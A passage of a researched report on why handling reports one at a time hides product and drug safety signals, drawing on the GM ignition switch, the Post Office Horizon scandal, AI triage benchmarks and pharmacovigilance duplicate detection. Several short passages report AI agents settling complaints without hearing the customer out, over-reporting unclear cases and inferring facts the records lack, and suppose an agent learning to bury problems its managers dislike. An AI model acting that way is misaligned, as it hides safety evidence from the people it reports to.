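More complaints were therefore reaching an investigator, but NHTSA opened about as many preliminary evaluations as before, an average of 18 a year from 2015 to 2017 and 17 a year from 2018 to 2021. It opened 88 investigations of all types in 2019. These figures understate the agency's influence, because manufacturers often announced a recall before it opened an investigation.

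### Searching the same complaints with hindsight

A simple count might have found the ignition fault. In *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry* (2026), Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues tried a statistical monitor on NHTSA's complaint database. For each combination of model and component, such as the Cobalt and its electrical system, they compared the previous year's complaints with a baseline for that component across all models. This is like comparing the heater's 2% with 0.5%.

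The calculation has four steps:

1. Express the difference between the two shares as a standardized effect size.
2. Multiply it by the logarithm of the number of complaints, so that a tiny number cannot produce a large score.
3. Convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is average.
4. Raise a flag if the mean score over 180 days is above 0.65, using a test at the 1% significance level.

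The monitor then merges flags less than a year apart into one "event" and drops events with very few complaints. The paper's printed formula divides complaints about a component in one model by complaints about that component across all models, which would make popular cars look worse. But in the paper's example, the Honda Accord has a good score despite many engine complaints, so the software probably divides by all complaints about that model instead.

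The monitor flagged 19 of 24 recalled models before their recall, some of them more than once. The 29 resulting events began an average of 7.43 years before the recall. The Saturn Ion's event began in May 2004. The Cobalt's first event began in June 2006 and was based on 29 complaints over 12 months, not many more than the retailer's 20 hot plugs.

NHTSA already had all of these complaints, so the result suggests that it could have started asking questions years earlier. The main uncertainty is how many other leads it would have had to look into. The monitor found 15,490 events in NHTSA's complaints between 1996 and 2025, or about 530 a year. NHTSA receives tens of thousands of complaints annually, so this is a much smaller number to review, and a small team could read a summary of every event. But 530 is also six times the number of investigations that NHTSA opened in 2019. Jones and colleagues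 did not measure the false alarm rate, and they describe the monitor as a way to choose what experts should examine.

Some of the matches with recalls may be coincidences. The average event lasted 798 days, and the events for all components add up to about 18 years of flagged time for each model that had any. The electrical category is also broad, covering lights and sensors as well as ignition switches, so a model with a long record of minor electrical complaints could easily have an event before any recall.

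The test also relied on hindsight. The researchers started from the list of recalled models and kept electrical events whose AI-written summaries contained the word "ignition". An analyst in 2004 would have had no such list and no reason to choose that word. The 24 models are those left after this filtering, so the total may omit recalled models with no matching event. If so, the monitor's real success rate was below 19 in 24.

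Jones and colleagues argue that the timing supports their method because 62% of the early events began between 2001 and 2007, when they say GM knew about the defect but had not acted. But they also say that GM's engineers knew by 2004 or 2005. And the period from 2001 to 2007 is about half of the time they searched before the recall, so 62% is not very surprising.

Three of the four authors work at DrivePulse, a company in this business, and the GM recall is their only detailed test. The early Ion and Cobalt events are still encouraging because they fit the stalling complaints NHTSA was receiving at the time. A stronger test would replay old complaints in order, with the alarm rules fixed in advance, and count false alarms as well as successes.

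### The Post Office and Horizon

NHTSA had nothing obvious to gain by overlooking the ignition switch, but the Post Office had money at stake. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office demanded the amount from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, so a report of an unexplained shortfall was also a dispute over who should pay.

*Judgment (No.3) “Common Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) is a High Court ruling in a case that about 550 people, mostly subpostmasters, brought against the Post Office. Both sides accepted that subpostmasters could not use Horizon to dispute a shortfall and had to phone a helpline. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, provided a separate telephone service for technical problems. Calls about one software fault could therefore have gone to two places, depending on whether the caller thought it was an accounting problem or a computer problem.

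Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, first called the helpline in October 2000, the month his branch got Horizon. In December, the system showed an unexplained variance of over £6,000. He worked out that Horizon had duplicated about £5,000 of transactions. Neither he nor the Post Office staff who visited the branch could explain the remaining £1,041.86, but the Post Office still asked him to pay.

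Bates refused, and repeatedly asked for access to the data he needed to check. In March 2002, about 15 months after the shortfall appeared, the Post Office wrote it off without telling him the cause. Its letter reserved the right to pursue him for future losses. This was the equivalent of the retailer's refund and closure. Bates kept rejecting shortfalls that he blamed on Horizon, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003.

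The same letter apologised for the delay and explained that the Post Office had needed "to formulate a consistent approach for all such cases". Fraser inferred that there were other cases. He did not decide at that stage whether Horizon had caused them, and he acknowledged that the write-off might have been a practical way to handle early difficulties with a new system. But the letter is good evidence that somebody at the Post Office was already thinking about these disputes as a group.

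According to Fraser's account of their case, the subpostmasters believed the Post Office had told them that nothing was wrong with Horizon and that nobody else was having such difficulties. He made no finding on this in the 2019 judgment. If the Post Office did tell them this, it would have discouraged them from looking for one another, and they had few other ways to find the pattern. Each could see only their own branch, while the Post Office held or controlled the transaction data and ran the accounts helpline.

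Some subpostmasters paid the shortfalls from their own money without accepting that they had done anything wrong, and the accounts then looked settled. Fraser found that the Post Office would not have written off Bates's £1,041.86 if he had paid when asked. That write-off is the clearest record of his dispute, and it exists because he kept arguing.

The Post Office could have seen one warning sign without any transaction data. It brought the prosecutions itself, so it could have compared the number of accusations before and after its new computer system, Horizon, arrived. Lord Arbuthnot, a politician who had taken up the subpostmasters' cause, recalled a "sudden rash of similar allegations" soon after the system's arrival. The law firm Howe + Co quoted him in closing submissions to the public inquiry for 157 subpostmasters, assistants and relatives, so this is one side's argument, and it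 relies on a witness who was looking back.

Subpostmasters eventually did much of the pooling of reports themselves. Bates founded a campaign group that others joined. During the trial, the Post Office's barrister challenged Bates's claim that 62 people in an earlier mediation scheme had never received their full contracts. A check found that 62 participants had ticked a box marked "Issues with contract", which the judge thought might amount to the same thing. That complaint was about paperwork, not software, but it was easy to count because the form had a box for it.

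Even in court, the Post Office maintained that no common theme connected the claimants. In December 2019 it lost a second judgment, on the software. A Post Office board paper summarises the judge's finding of a "material risk" that bugs in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branches. It also records that he criticised the Post Office and Fujitsu for failing to investigate possible IT problems properly and for being too quick to blame the person running the branch.

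### How much was due to reading reports singly

The best evidence that case-by-case handling hid a signal comes from NHTSA's complaint screening. Screeners dismissed air bag complaints for lack of a trend, but half of the screeners did not routinely search for one. A police officer found five matching complaints on a public website. Better searching and coding of complaints would have directly addressed this failure.

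Workload caused part of the failure. An AI agent would not have to rush through 330 complaints a day, so it might well have done better than NHTSA's first screener. But software can also miss reports without anyone noticing, as with the .docx files.

Screeners can also miss a pattern because they lack the knowledge to recognize it. The trooper's report discussed the stalls, the switch and the air bags together, yet two NHTSA employees still missed the connection. Three screeners assigned to air bag incidents had no training in air bags, and officials admitted that they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to open. Pooling more reports would not necessarily have helped them. An AI agent with the same knowledge gap could read every complaint in the database and still miss the connection.

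NHTSA's managers also discouraged some investigations. They preferred cases likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of the investigations in 2011 and 2012 ended in one. Three screeners told the auditors that they hesitated to propose an investigation if their managers had rejected similar ones. An AI agent trained on past escalation decisions might likewise learn which problems managers did not want to hear about.

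The 2015 audit did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew. If GM's engineers understood the fault by 2005, as Jones and colleagues report, the company did not need a pattern in public complaints to find it. Pooling those complaints would have given NHTSA a way to find the fault without relying on GM.

Horizon is weaker evidence that case-by-case handling hides patterns, because the Post Office had strong reasons not to look for a common cause. It told the court that the claimants' case, if broadly right, would be an "existential threat" to the way it did business. Closing disputes individually probably helped to isolate subpostmasters from one another. But the Post Office knew of more than one disputed shortfall by 2002, and it was still denying any common theme 15 years later. A more accurate count of disputes would have gone to the Post Office itself, which was demanding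 that subpostmasters cover the shortfalls.

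## What is known about AI agents that handle reports

Researchers have tested AI models on much of the work that NHTSA's screeners did by hand, such as deciding which reports matter and what caused the problem. The best models are often right, but almost all of these tests give them one report at a time. No published study appears to compare how well an organisation detected aggregate signals before and after an AI agent took over its triage. Predictions about how an agent would handle the heater's 20 hot-plug complaints therefore have to rely on tests that measured something else.

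### Answering complaints

The simulation in which models offered compensation after hearing little of the customer's story is part of ServiceBench, a test Ng and colleagues published in October 2026. The test has 2,500 scenarios in 184 categories, covering airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride hailing and delivery. The researchers began with real complaints that customers posted to companies' accounts on X. These posts were too short to support a whole conversation, so the researchers added a plausible history to each. They then tested seven models in the role of the agent.

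GPT-5 scored each finished conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and how well the remedy fitted the harm. On retail complaints, GPT-5 averaged 3.73, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3.68 and GPT-4o mini 2.46. Because GPT-5 was grading its own work, Ng and colleagues also tried three other models as judges and compared the scores with human ratings. All seven agents scored higher on the remedy than on the other two criteria.

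In one side experiment, agents scored higher when they received the customer's full story at the outset, so part of their trouble was not asking for it. In another, agents tended to stay passive when the customer was passive. Such an agent might therefore learn very little from a customer who mildly wonders whether the heater's plug should be so hot.

No mark depends on what happens to the product, so an agent could earn full marks without recording the hot plug. The test also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether employees would have asked more questions. Six of the seven models are over a year old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

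### Deciding which patient safety events to report

Minnesota requires hospitals to report 29 kinds of adverse health event, and their staff have to work out which incidents qualify. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on this task, using 5,074 invented cases.

The researchers broke the state's policy into "clause cards", each listing the facts that make one type of event reportable or not. A language model wrote incident narratives around those facts, borrowing settings and style from real Japanese incident reports. Automated checks rejected any narrative that did not match its card. Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of the finished cases and agreed with the intended answer on 87.

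In 3,455 cases, the narrative contained everything the model needed. In another 1,362, the narrative left out a decisive fact, which the model could request from a simulated records system. In the remaining 257, the facts were complete but the policy did not cover the case or contradicted itself, and the correct response was to refer the case to a person.

| Model | Correct, complete cases | Correct, missing facts | Correct, unclear policy | Asked nothing when facts were missing |
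|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.8% | 67.9% | 6.2% | 77.1% |
| MedGemma (27B) | 60.3% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 perform almost equally well on complete cases, but GPT-5 hardly ever recognised when the policy was unclear. It called 72% of those unclear cases reportable. Han and colleagues worry that this would swamp safety managers with false alarms. Over-reporting is less harmful than under-reporting for finding aggregate signals, because somebody receives the report, but a manager with too many reports may skim them, as NHTSA's first screener did.

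In PSEBench's unclear cases, the facts are known but the rule is in doubt. With a hot plug, the retailer may have a clear rule but only weak evidence of a defect, and PSEBench doesn't test what a model does with weak evidence. If an event doesn't meet the state's criteria, the correct answer is "not reportable", even if it is one of 20 similar events that each get the same answer.

The models' reasons were also less reliable than their verdicts. GPT-5.5 reached the right verdict in 94.6% of all cases, but scored only 74.3% for citing the right parts of the policy. That score is an F1, which penalizes both missing and incorrect citations. A hospital that later grouped its closed cases by the recorded reasons would be relying on the less reliable part of the models' output.

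### Judging whether a drug caused a reaction

Drug safety assessors often use the Naranjo scale, a set of ten scored questions about a single case. The total score rates the link between drug and reaction as doubtful, possible, probable or definite. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a system that divides this assessment among four AI agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. One agent searches the medical literature, another checks the drug's label, a third decides whether a doctor could observe or measure the reaction, and the fourth writes up the clinical reasoning.

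The test used 215 reports from the US Food and Drug Administration's database. A report can name several drugs and several reactions, so there were 1,562 drug-reaction pairs to judge. Ratings made with MARCA fell into the same class as the expert ratings for 79.4% of pairs.

That figure overstates the agents' performance. Experts rated 867 of the pairs doubtful, so a system that always answered "doubtful" would have matched them 56% of the time. A single report supplied 371 pairs, nearly a quarter of the total. A junior assessor, rather than the agents, set the scores after reading the agents' reasoning. According to the paper, "the junior assessor" also drafted the expert ratings. The 79.4% is therefore the result of a person working with AI agents, possibly the same person who had earlier drafted the ratings used for comparison.

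The disagreements are more informative. They were most common over whether something other than the drug could have caused the reaction, where a lower score generally means the assessor was readier to accept another cause. The MARCA score was lower than the experts' for 205 pairs and higher for only 23. This resembles the agent that blames the extension lead, although Lopez and colleagues note that they can't tell from their data which side was right.

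Of the 685 pairs that experts considered possible, the MARCA ratings put 195, or 28%, in the doubtful class. A company that left doubtful reports out of its counts would lose all 195. It can avoid this by counting every report, whatever its rating.

In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on its own, using 723 reports from the same database. The model chose the same class as the experts for only 45% of them. Missing treatment dates were a common reason for disagreement. The experts gave no points for timing in 99% of cases, while the model often inferred from the context that the timing was plausible and gave two points.

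As a result, GPT-5.2's total scores were higher than the experts' on average, while MARCA's were lower. A company that switched from MARCA to GPT-5.2 could see its "probable" ratings rise even though its drugs hadn't changed.

Heckmann and colleagues raised agreement to 72% by adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. The best temperature differed from case to case, and they found it by scoring each setting against the experts' answers, so the 72% can't be used to predict agreement on reports that no expert has judged yet.

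Expert judgement is an uncertain standard in any case. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes an FDA study in which three people rated how likely it was that a drug had caused the event in each report. All three agreed on only 61% of reports, even after the researchers had merged five classes into two.

### What the agents could see of other reports

Two of these four tests gave the model some access to earlier cases.

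| Test | What the model judged | Other reports it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | One complaint | None in the main test; sample past cases in a side experiment |
| Han and colleagues | One event | None |
| Lopez and colleagues | One drug and one reaction | Up to three past cases, for three of the ten questions |
| Heckmann and colleagues | One report | None |

MARCA gave the model past cases to use as precedents, each with the expert's score and reasoning. For two of the three questions, the search favoured cases involving the same drug. The cases did not show how many similar reports existed.

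The precedents may have improved consistency. Lopez and colleagues looked at 60 pairs where an initial score had differed from the experts' on at least one of the three questions. On the question about other causes, agreement was 65% without precedents and 83% with them. This is weak evidence, because they chose pairs that had disagreements and could not trace the saved scores to the original runs.

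Precedents also improved some of the complaint agents. GPT-5's average mark rose from 3.45 to 3.67 with sample cases and to 3.92 with written procedures, but with both it was only 3.58. Ng and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble reconciling the specific examples with the general instructions. Giving an agent past complaints may therefore make it worse at answering the present one, which is a reason to have a separate process pool them.

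### Automated triage already in use

Drug safety bodies use automated triage, but the best-documented example, a model from the Swedish Medical Products Agency, sorts reports without closing any. *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports* (Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which is presumably the one that CIOMS lists as in routine use.

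People who send reports to the agency tick a box if the reaction was serious, and assessors read those reports first. If the sender leaves the box unticked, a report of a dangerous reaction can wait in the queue. The model predicts from the report's wording whether the reaction was serious, so that the agency can move mislabelled reports forward.

Bergman and colleagues tested the model on 3,443 reports from the first half of 2021, excluding those about Covid-19 vaccines. It identified 66% of the serious reports, and 80% of the reports it flagged were serious. On a separate set of 200 reports, its accuracy was 78.5%, while two experienced assessors scored 78% and 80%. The assessors caught more of the serious reports in that set, with 77% and 74% compared to the model's 66%. Some of the model's apparent errors are probably labelling errors, because the agency never downgrades a report that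 arrived marked as serious.

The researchers gave the model no field naming the drug, to avoid bias for or against particular products. This is sensible for judging seriousness, but it leaves the model with little means of prioritising reports about a drug that has begun to attract unusual ones. That limitation matters little here because the model changes only the order in which people read the reports. Assessors still process every report, and someone can count them all later.

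According to Bergman and colleagues, the French health authorities also use models that identify adverse reactions in reports and classify their seriousness.

Drug safety bodies have also automated some of the pooling. CIOMS lists software that finds duplicate reports and groups similar ones in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. The Dutch monitoring centre Lareb uses predictive models to pick out possible signals from its counts. A report that an automated system ranks low can still contribute to a signal through these routes.

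Much less is known about what happens inside pharmaceutical companies. CIOMS notes that they may rely largely on vendors' software, which nobody has described publicly, and that much of the research in the field has never led to routine use.

Finding duplicates is one of the few AI tasks in this field that requires comparing reports, and the FDA's safety reviewers welcomed it. One told Ball and colleagues that the algorithm "did find some cases that would have been missed". The algorithm looked for the same clues as the reviewers did, and they could quickly check its proposed matches. They were sceptical about software for judging causes, a task they found hard themselves, and they could not easily follow the software's reasoning. Their reaction hints that staff may more readily accept an agent that groups reports than one that judges them.

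### The argument for hybrid systems

Wu and colleagues at the FDA argued in August 2026 for dividing the work in a similar way. They call a task "computable" if its inputs, steps and outputs can be specified precisely and someone can check the result. They would therefore automate duplicate detection but leave judgements of cause to experts.

In the proposed hybrid system, a large language model reads the narratives and answers reviewers' questions. For well-defined tasks, it uses smaller trained models, fixed rules and medical dictionaries. The system logs each of these steps.

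Wu and colleagues illustrate the case for small models with a pilot study on extracting safety-related concepts from reports. They trained BioBERT, a small model pretrained on biomedical text, on 80% of about 800 hand-labeled FDA reports and tested it on the rest. It scored an F1 of 0.54. Meta's Llama-4, which received instructions but no training on the task, scored 0.42. On a set of vaccine reports, BioBERT scored 0.53 and Llama-4 scored 0.31.

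Llama-4 is not a current leading model, and Wu and colleagues present the result only as an illustration. The score also depended on exactly where each phrase began and ended, which Llama-4 often got wrong. Those errors matter if a regulator wants to trace every item back to the text, but the retailer could still count a hot plug if the model had marked one word too many. Still, 0.54 is not a strong score, so the pilot doesn't show that either model is good enough to supply the counts.

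A better argument for small models is that their mistakes tend to be more stable and easier to analyse, so comparisons between products may still hold. But Wu and colleagues also list brittleness to new patterns among the weaknesses of small models. A new fault may well produce a description that was not in the training data, and a large model has a better chance of making sense of it. For aggregate signals, this is the most persuasive reason to combine the two. The small model would sort reports into known categories consistently, and the large one would look for reports that fit none of them.

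The large model's output also needs checking. In another small pilot, which used a single series of cases, a language model classified some ambiguous cases as fit for a causal judgement that human reviewers had found unfit. Summaries can also leave out details that would change how a reviewer interprets a signal.

### An agent with live customers

Alibaba's experiment on Taobao is the clearest observed case of an AI agent doing triage. The Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes the system, which Taobao first deployed in May 2024. A language model sent incoming chats either to the AI agent, if it could take them, or straight to a person.

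Tuck School of Business professor Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu conducted the experiment with Wang and colleagues. It ran for 17 days and covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Overall, service became faster, but its quality did not improve. Chats that people handled from the start became slightly faster and received slightly higher ratings, perhaps because the agent had taken on some of the work.

Human workers generally preserved the quality of service when the agent handed over a request beyond its abilities, but the outcome was usually poor when the agent handed over because it had detected frustration or scepticism. Lu attributes the poor outcomes partly to workers making less effort with angry customers because they expect to fail.

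A customer whose heater has malfunctioned twice may well be angry, and may also have the most detail to report. If the worker who takes over is trying less hard, they could fail to record some of that detail. This is only a possibility, since the experiment did not track what happened to reports of faulty products.

The payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024, then brought people back after the AI agents struggled with complex problems. This might have provided a natural comparison between AI agents and people, but the account from Tuck School of Business does not cover whether Klarna noticed recurring faults sooner or later during that period.

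### What the error rates imply for the heater

Even without a direct comparison, one can estimate how much a given error rate would weaken a signal. Suppose an agent records only two-thirds of the hot plugs that customers mention, which is about the share of serious reports that the Swedish model detected in a different task. The table repeats the earlier heater calculation with such losses, starting from odds of 1 in 10,000 and taking the baseline from the same incomplete records.

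| Hot-plug mentions recorded | Heater's count | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 175,000 | 17 to 1 |
| Two-thirds, for every product | 13 | 2,100 | About 1 to 5 |
| One-third for the heater, two-thirds for other products | 7 | 3 | 3 in 10,000 |

An even loss weakens the evidence considerably but leaves enough to justify testing some heaters. With the uneven loss in the last row, 1,000 complaints provide only as much evidence as a single hot-plug complaint. The two rows differ by about six or seven records out of 100,000, far too few to show up in an agent's overall accuracy.

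An organisation therefore needs to know whether its agent's errors are spread evenly across products, which the overall scores in these tests do not show. It also needs to know whether a report can still be counted after the agent has handled it, as it can in Sweden.

The tests also don't establish that agents would miss more signals than the people they replace. Bergman and colleagues compared their model with human assessors on the same reports and got mixed results. Ng and colleagues had no human agents to compare with, and Han and colleagues used their experts only to check the cases. NHTSA's first screener forwarded so few of the complaints about cars with the faulty switch that an agent could miss many reports and still do better than he did.

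## Recording and grouping reports so that they can be counted

A triage agent can close a complaint without finding the cause, as long as it first records enough detail for someone to count the complaint later. The retailer then needs a way to group those records, because 20 customers may each describe a hot plug differently.

### What to record before closing a report

Suppose a customer writes that the plug on a new heater became too hot to touch, and the agent replies with safety advice and a refund. The agent's record of the conversation could make it easy or hard to count this report with similar ones.

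| Field | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's words | Not kept | "Plug too hot to touch after two hours. It's straight into the wall, no extension." |
| Product and version | Heater | Model, batch code, order number |
| Time and place | Closed 16 November | Happened 14 November, reported 16 November, rented flat in Leeds |
| Outcome | Customer satisfied | Brown mark on socket, nobody hurt, customer still has the heater |
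| Coded problem | Advice request | Plug hot (coded by the agent, code list version 7) |
| Reason for closure | Resolved | Refund accepted, cause unknown |
| Rejected explanations | None | Extension lead, because the customer didn't use one |
| Uncertainty | None | Socket may be worn, nobody has checked |

A search for hot plugs would miss the poor record, even though each of its entries is defensible. The customer's own words are the most valuable field because the retailer can search them later for details that no code would have covered. If an engineer later suspects a part that clicks before it overheats, the retailer can search old complaints for clicking.

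The agent should record its interpretation separately from what the customer described. The fault-ticket system built by Javaji and colleagues links each claim in its reports to a word-for-word passage from the source and marks how well the passage supports it. The retailer's agent could likewise link "plug hot" to the customer's words, "too hot to touch". The agent should be especially cautious when recording causes. On 987 real telecoms tickets, the fault-ticket system identified at least the right family of components only about 60% of the time, and it did worse on hardware than on software.

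The agent should use its one or two questions on details that are hard to recover later. *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports* (Ward, Thorsen and colleagues, 2019) covers 963 Danish reports of health problems after vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV). The vaccination date was incomplete in 65 reports, but the researchers could look it up in a national register. The start date was incomplete or missing for 75% of the symptoms, and the researchers had to estimate many of those dates. Similarly, the retailer can find the purchase date in its order system at any time, but only the customer knows when the plug got hot.

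Drug companies set a minimum for what counts as a report. According to *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), a report can enter the safety database of the drug company GSK if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected reaction and at least one suspected GSK product. Nobody has to show that the product caused the reaction. A similar rule for the retailer might require a customer, a product and a suspected fault, which would exclude the poor record because it names no fault.

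The minimum information determines only whether a report counts. An investigator may need other details, such as whether the customer used an extension lead. For the same reason, the standard format for exchanging drug safety reports has room for a written account as well as fixed fields.

### Broad and narrow codes

The retailer could file complaints about hot plugs under a broad code, such as "electrical fault", or under several narrow ones, such as "plug discoloured" and "plug melted". Either choice can hide the signal. Suppose other electrical faults account for 6% of complaints about every product, and four narrow codes would each receive a quarter of the hot-plug complaints. The likelihood ratios below are based on the earlier assumption that a defect would raise the share of hot-plug complaints from 0.5% to 1.5%.

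| Code | Heater complaints | Expected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fault | 80 | 65 | 5 |
| Hot plug | 20 | 5 | 175,000 |
| Plug discoloured | 5 | 1.25 | 20 |

The broad code hides the hot plugs among faulty switches and dead displays, while the narrow code gives a count too small to be convincing. The retailer can add narrow codes together at any time, but it can split a broad code only by rereading the complaints. It therefore makes sense to store narrow codes and count them at several levels.

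In MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for coding adverse events, each "preferred term" describes a single medical concept and belongs to groups at three progressively broader levels. *Dysesthesia associated with GLP-1 agonist therapies* looked for reports of abnormal sensations, such as tingling, in people taking a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. It searched for a group of related terms, "Paraesthesia and dysesthesia", so that it would find these reports whichever of the terms the coder had chosen.

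Narrow codes also give coders more chances to disagree. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* found that reports of the same case in the US Food and Drug Administration's database often differ on important fields. It describes preferred terms as especially prone to differences in coding practice. An agent may be more consistent than a group of people, but a new version may code the same words differently. The retailer should therefore record which version assigned each code, and run the old and new versions on the same sample before switching.

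Codes also have to be revisable, because the right category may not exist when the first reports arrive. Recoding could have brought together the General Motors ignition reports scattered across several categories. A revision should keep the old code alongside the new one and apply to reports about every product. If the retailer rereads only its heater complaints for overlooked hot plugs, the heater's count will rise while the baseline stays the same, and part of the signal will come from the rereading.

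### Duplicate reports

One customer may complain by chat, then by email, then through a consumer organisation. Drug safety databases receive duplicate reports on a much larger scale, since a doctor, a patient and a drug company may all report the same case. The World Health Organization's VigiBase held 44 million reports in January 2026. Its duplicate-detection software, vigiMatch, has been in use for more than a decade. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version.

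1. It considers only pairs of reports that share at least one drug and at least one broad class of adverse event.
2. It scores how well the drugs, adverse events, age, sex and onset date match. Each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, here for one shared case against two unrelated ones. A match on a rare drug therefore counts for more than a match on paracetamol. A mismatch lowers the score, and a missing detail leaves it unchanged.
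3. It collects other dates from the fixed fields and the written account, and gives partial credit for dates a few days apart. It ignores 1 January, which some organisations used to enter when they didn't know the month and day.
4. It also checks whether one report cites the other's reference number. It then adds up the scores, using weights learned from pairs that people had labelled, and compares the total with a threshold. Drugs and vaccines have separate weights.
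5. It rejects a pair if age, sex and dates disagree on balance, even if the drugs and adverse events match perfectly.

The last step is especially important for detecting signals. A new side effect produces many reports that combine the same drug with the same unusual problem, and so does one case reported many times. Software that matched reports only by drug and problem would tend to merge the reports that make up a signal.

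The previous version of vigiMatch had a similar weakness. It judged rarity by worldwide figures, so two unrelated patients looked suspiciously alike if they took a drug that was common in their country but rare globally. Mass treatment campaigns made this worse because they produce many similar patients with similar dates. Barrett and colleagues ran both versions on all the reports from three countries. A doctor then checked 15 suspected duplicate pairs per version in each country.

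| Country | Reports | Old version would remove | Real duplicates among 15 pairs | New version would remove | Real duplicates among 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African country A | 19,042 | 5,679 | 0 | 286 | 6 |
| African country B | 4,363 | 860 | 0 | 120 | 13 |
| European country | 1,004 | 28 | 8 | 17 | 6 |

In country A, the old version would have discarded 30% of all reports. Fifteen pairs are too few to estimate how many of those reports were real duplicates, especially since most of the pairs come from large groups of similar reports. But the old version could easily have discarded much of the evidence of a drug problem confined to that country.

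The new version is better but still makes many mistakes. In a larger check, 92% of the vaccine pairs it flagged were real duplicates, but only 54% of the drug pairs were. It found between 40% and 86% of known drug duplicates, depending on the test set. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* concludes that, for signal detection, removing duplicates imperfectly is probably better than leaving them all in. This is reasonable if the mistakes are spread thinly across the database, which they were not in country A.

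For the heater, counting 10 customers' repeat complaints as separate reports raises the likelihood ratio from 3 to 175,000, and wrongly merging 20 customers' reports into 10 pairs lowers it from 175,000 to 3.

The retailer can identify most repeat complaints by order number, whereas VigiBase no longer holds even patients' initials. However, a landlord who bought 15 heaters in one order may be complaining about several faulty plugs, and serial numbers would show whether the complaints concern the same heater. Comparing every complaint with every other would take little computing time. The retailer's 100,000 complaints make about five billion pairs, and vigiMatch compares about a billion pairs a second on one large cloud server.

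Linking suspected duplicates is safer than deleting them, because the retailer can then count the complaints with and without them. If four pairs among the 20 hot-plug complaints look like duplicates, the true count is between 16 and 20, and the odds of a defect range from about 1 to 5 at 16 complaints to about 17 to 1 at 20. The retailer should test some heaters in either case, so it doesn't need to find out first whether the four pairs are duplicates.

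### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Good records don't help much if people keep problems to themselves or share them only within one company. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

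The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 in response. Anyone can use it to report a hazard or a mistake, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, helps to fund the system, but the space agency NASA receives the reports. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would be reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

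The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protection people get in return for reporting. The FAA will not use a report against anyone in enforcement, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have reported the violation to NASA within 10 days of committing it or becoming aware of it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years.

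NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days, assign it to a broad category and decide how urgently to process it.
2. They combine reports of the same event into one record.
3. They select some reports for detailed coding, and may phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
4. NASA removes identifying details. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name and contact details, stamped with the date, as proof that they reported.
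5. The coded record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever has the authority to fix it, without naming the reporter. It issues "alert bulletins" for urgent hazards and "for your information" notices for others, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. One notice in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting to land. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed it running in different directions, which someone looking at only one chart would have had no reason to suspect. An FAA office promised to have the charts corrected.

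NASA cannot order a correction, and alerts are rare. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

Reporting has grown from about 400 reports a month in the early days to more than 10,000 in most recent months. People may report because the recipient is independent, because they are protected from penalties or because they get a dated receipt, but the growth does not show how much each reason contributes. Online forms have made reporting easier, and organisations can now forward copies of their internal reports. US regulators evidently still consider protection important. In October 2026, the FAA issued an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

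The same confidentiality limits later investigation. Once NASA has returned the contact details, nobody can ask the reporter which software version the aircraft was running, even if a later report suggests that the version matters. For reports that don't receive detailed coding, only the broad category appears to be kept. The system is therefore better suited to spotting a hazard while a report is fresh than to answering new questions from old reports.

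Most of the retailer's customers want a refund, so they are happy to give their names. But a customer who used an extension lead may hide it for fear of losing the refund. The agent can prevent this by telling customers that the refund does not depend on their answer. Having an independent recipient for reports is more useful when the organisation has power over the reporter, as the Post Office had over its subpostmasters.

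### Finding groups that have no code

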